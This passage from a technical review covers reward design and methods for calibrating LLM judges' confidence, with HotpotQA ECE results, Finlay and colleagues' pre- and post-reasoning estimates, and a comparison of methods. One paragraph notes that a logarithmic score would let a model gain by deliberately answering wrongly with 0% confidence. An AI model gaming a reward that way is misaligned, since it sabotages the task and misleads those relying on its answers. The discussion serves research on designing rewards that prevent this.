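Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% and about 0.21 if it states 99%. In general, a model that states the true probability $p$ earns an expected reward of $p^2$. This increases with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

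The logarithmic score lacks this second property. If it replaced the squared error, the model would get about −0.19 on average for an answer with a 50% chance of being right, but it could get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

On HotpotQA, the new reward reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy changed only from 63.0% to 62.1%. The model's prompt also asked it to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number. To separate the two effects, the researchers tried each model with and without this analysis:

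| Training reward | Uncertainty analysis | HotpotQA: ECE | Six other test sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | no | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only | yes | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness and calibration | no | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Correctness and calibration | yes | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The reward had a much larger effect than the analysis. Some error remained on other test sets, so a judge trained on one policy may be unreliable when used on another.

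Finlay and colleagues had their models state their confidence both before and after reasoning. The training signal for the first estimate was weak. Its target, the success rate over several attempts at a question, is the same for every attempt, so the reward varied little between attempts. The researchers solved this by training the first estimate alone for a while before adding the rest.

Their results show that reasoning can make a model's confidence better at distinguishing its correct answers from its errors. On maths problems, the 30-billion-parameter model's average confidence before reasoning was 93.6% for questions it went on to answer correctly and 91.2% for those it got wrong. After reasoning, the averages were 86.8% and 64.6%. Average confidence fell even for correct answers, but the gap grew from 2 points to 22.

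Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets, so that the number after reasoning had to match the success rate over all attempts. On maths, the swap made little difference for the 7-billion-parameter model but raised the larger model's ECE from 0.022 to 0.087. It raised ECE for both models on three other question sets. Even with the original targets, the larger model was overconfident by about 40 points on SimpleQA, where only 5% of its answers were correct.

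Other researchers have proposed different rewards. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that increasing the weight of the Brier penalty trades accuracy against calibration. The calculation above doesn't rule this out, because it describes the best possible model, which training may not reach. Its method instead rewards a model for being more confident at points in its reasoning from which it is more likely to succeed. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses confidence stated during the reasoning as well as confidence in the final answer.

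### What each method requires

| Method | Access needed | Labelled data used | Extra work per case | Tested on rule compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Hidden states | 4,000 verdicts | Almost none | Partly, by comparing answers to precise instructions |
| Vote share | Text output from runs that can vary | None | About nine more runs | Partly, on the same comparisons |
| VERDI | Written analysis | About 360 to 480 texts per rubric | Almost none | Yes, on written company rubrics |
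| Separate calibrator | The trace, and a second model to train | 388,336 alerts | One run of a second model | No |
| Calibration reward | Ability to train the judge | 20,000 to 30,000 questions | A longer output | No |

Averaging the reasoned score with the direct one needs no labels, but it requires token probabilities in both modes.

An operator using a commercial judge that hides both its probabilities and its reasoning can still use vote share, or VERDI if the visible output includes an analysis. The probe takes little compute to run on an open model, but the operator may have to retrain it whenever the judge changes. The calibrator and the calibration reward require far more data, and few companies have that much for their own policies. Both also need labels marking which verdicts were right. If reviewers disagree about what a rule means, the methods will learn whichever interpretation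 the labels reflect.

None of these studies compares a judge's calibration on the same written policy before reasoning, after reasoning and after recovery. VERDI's production test uses written rubrics but has no direct verdicts for comparison.
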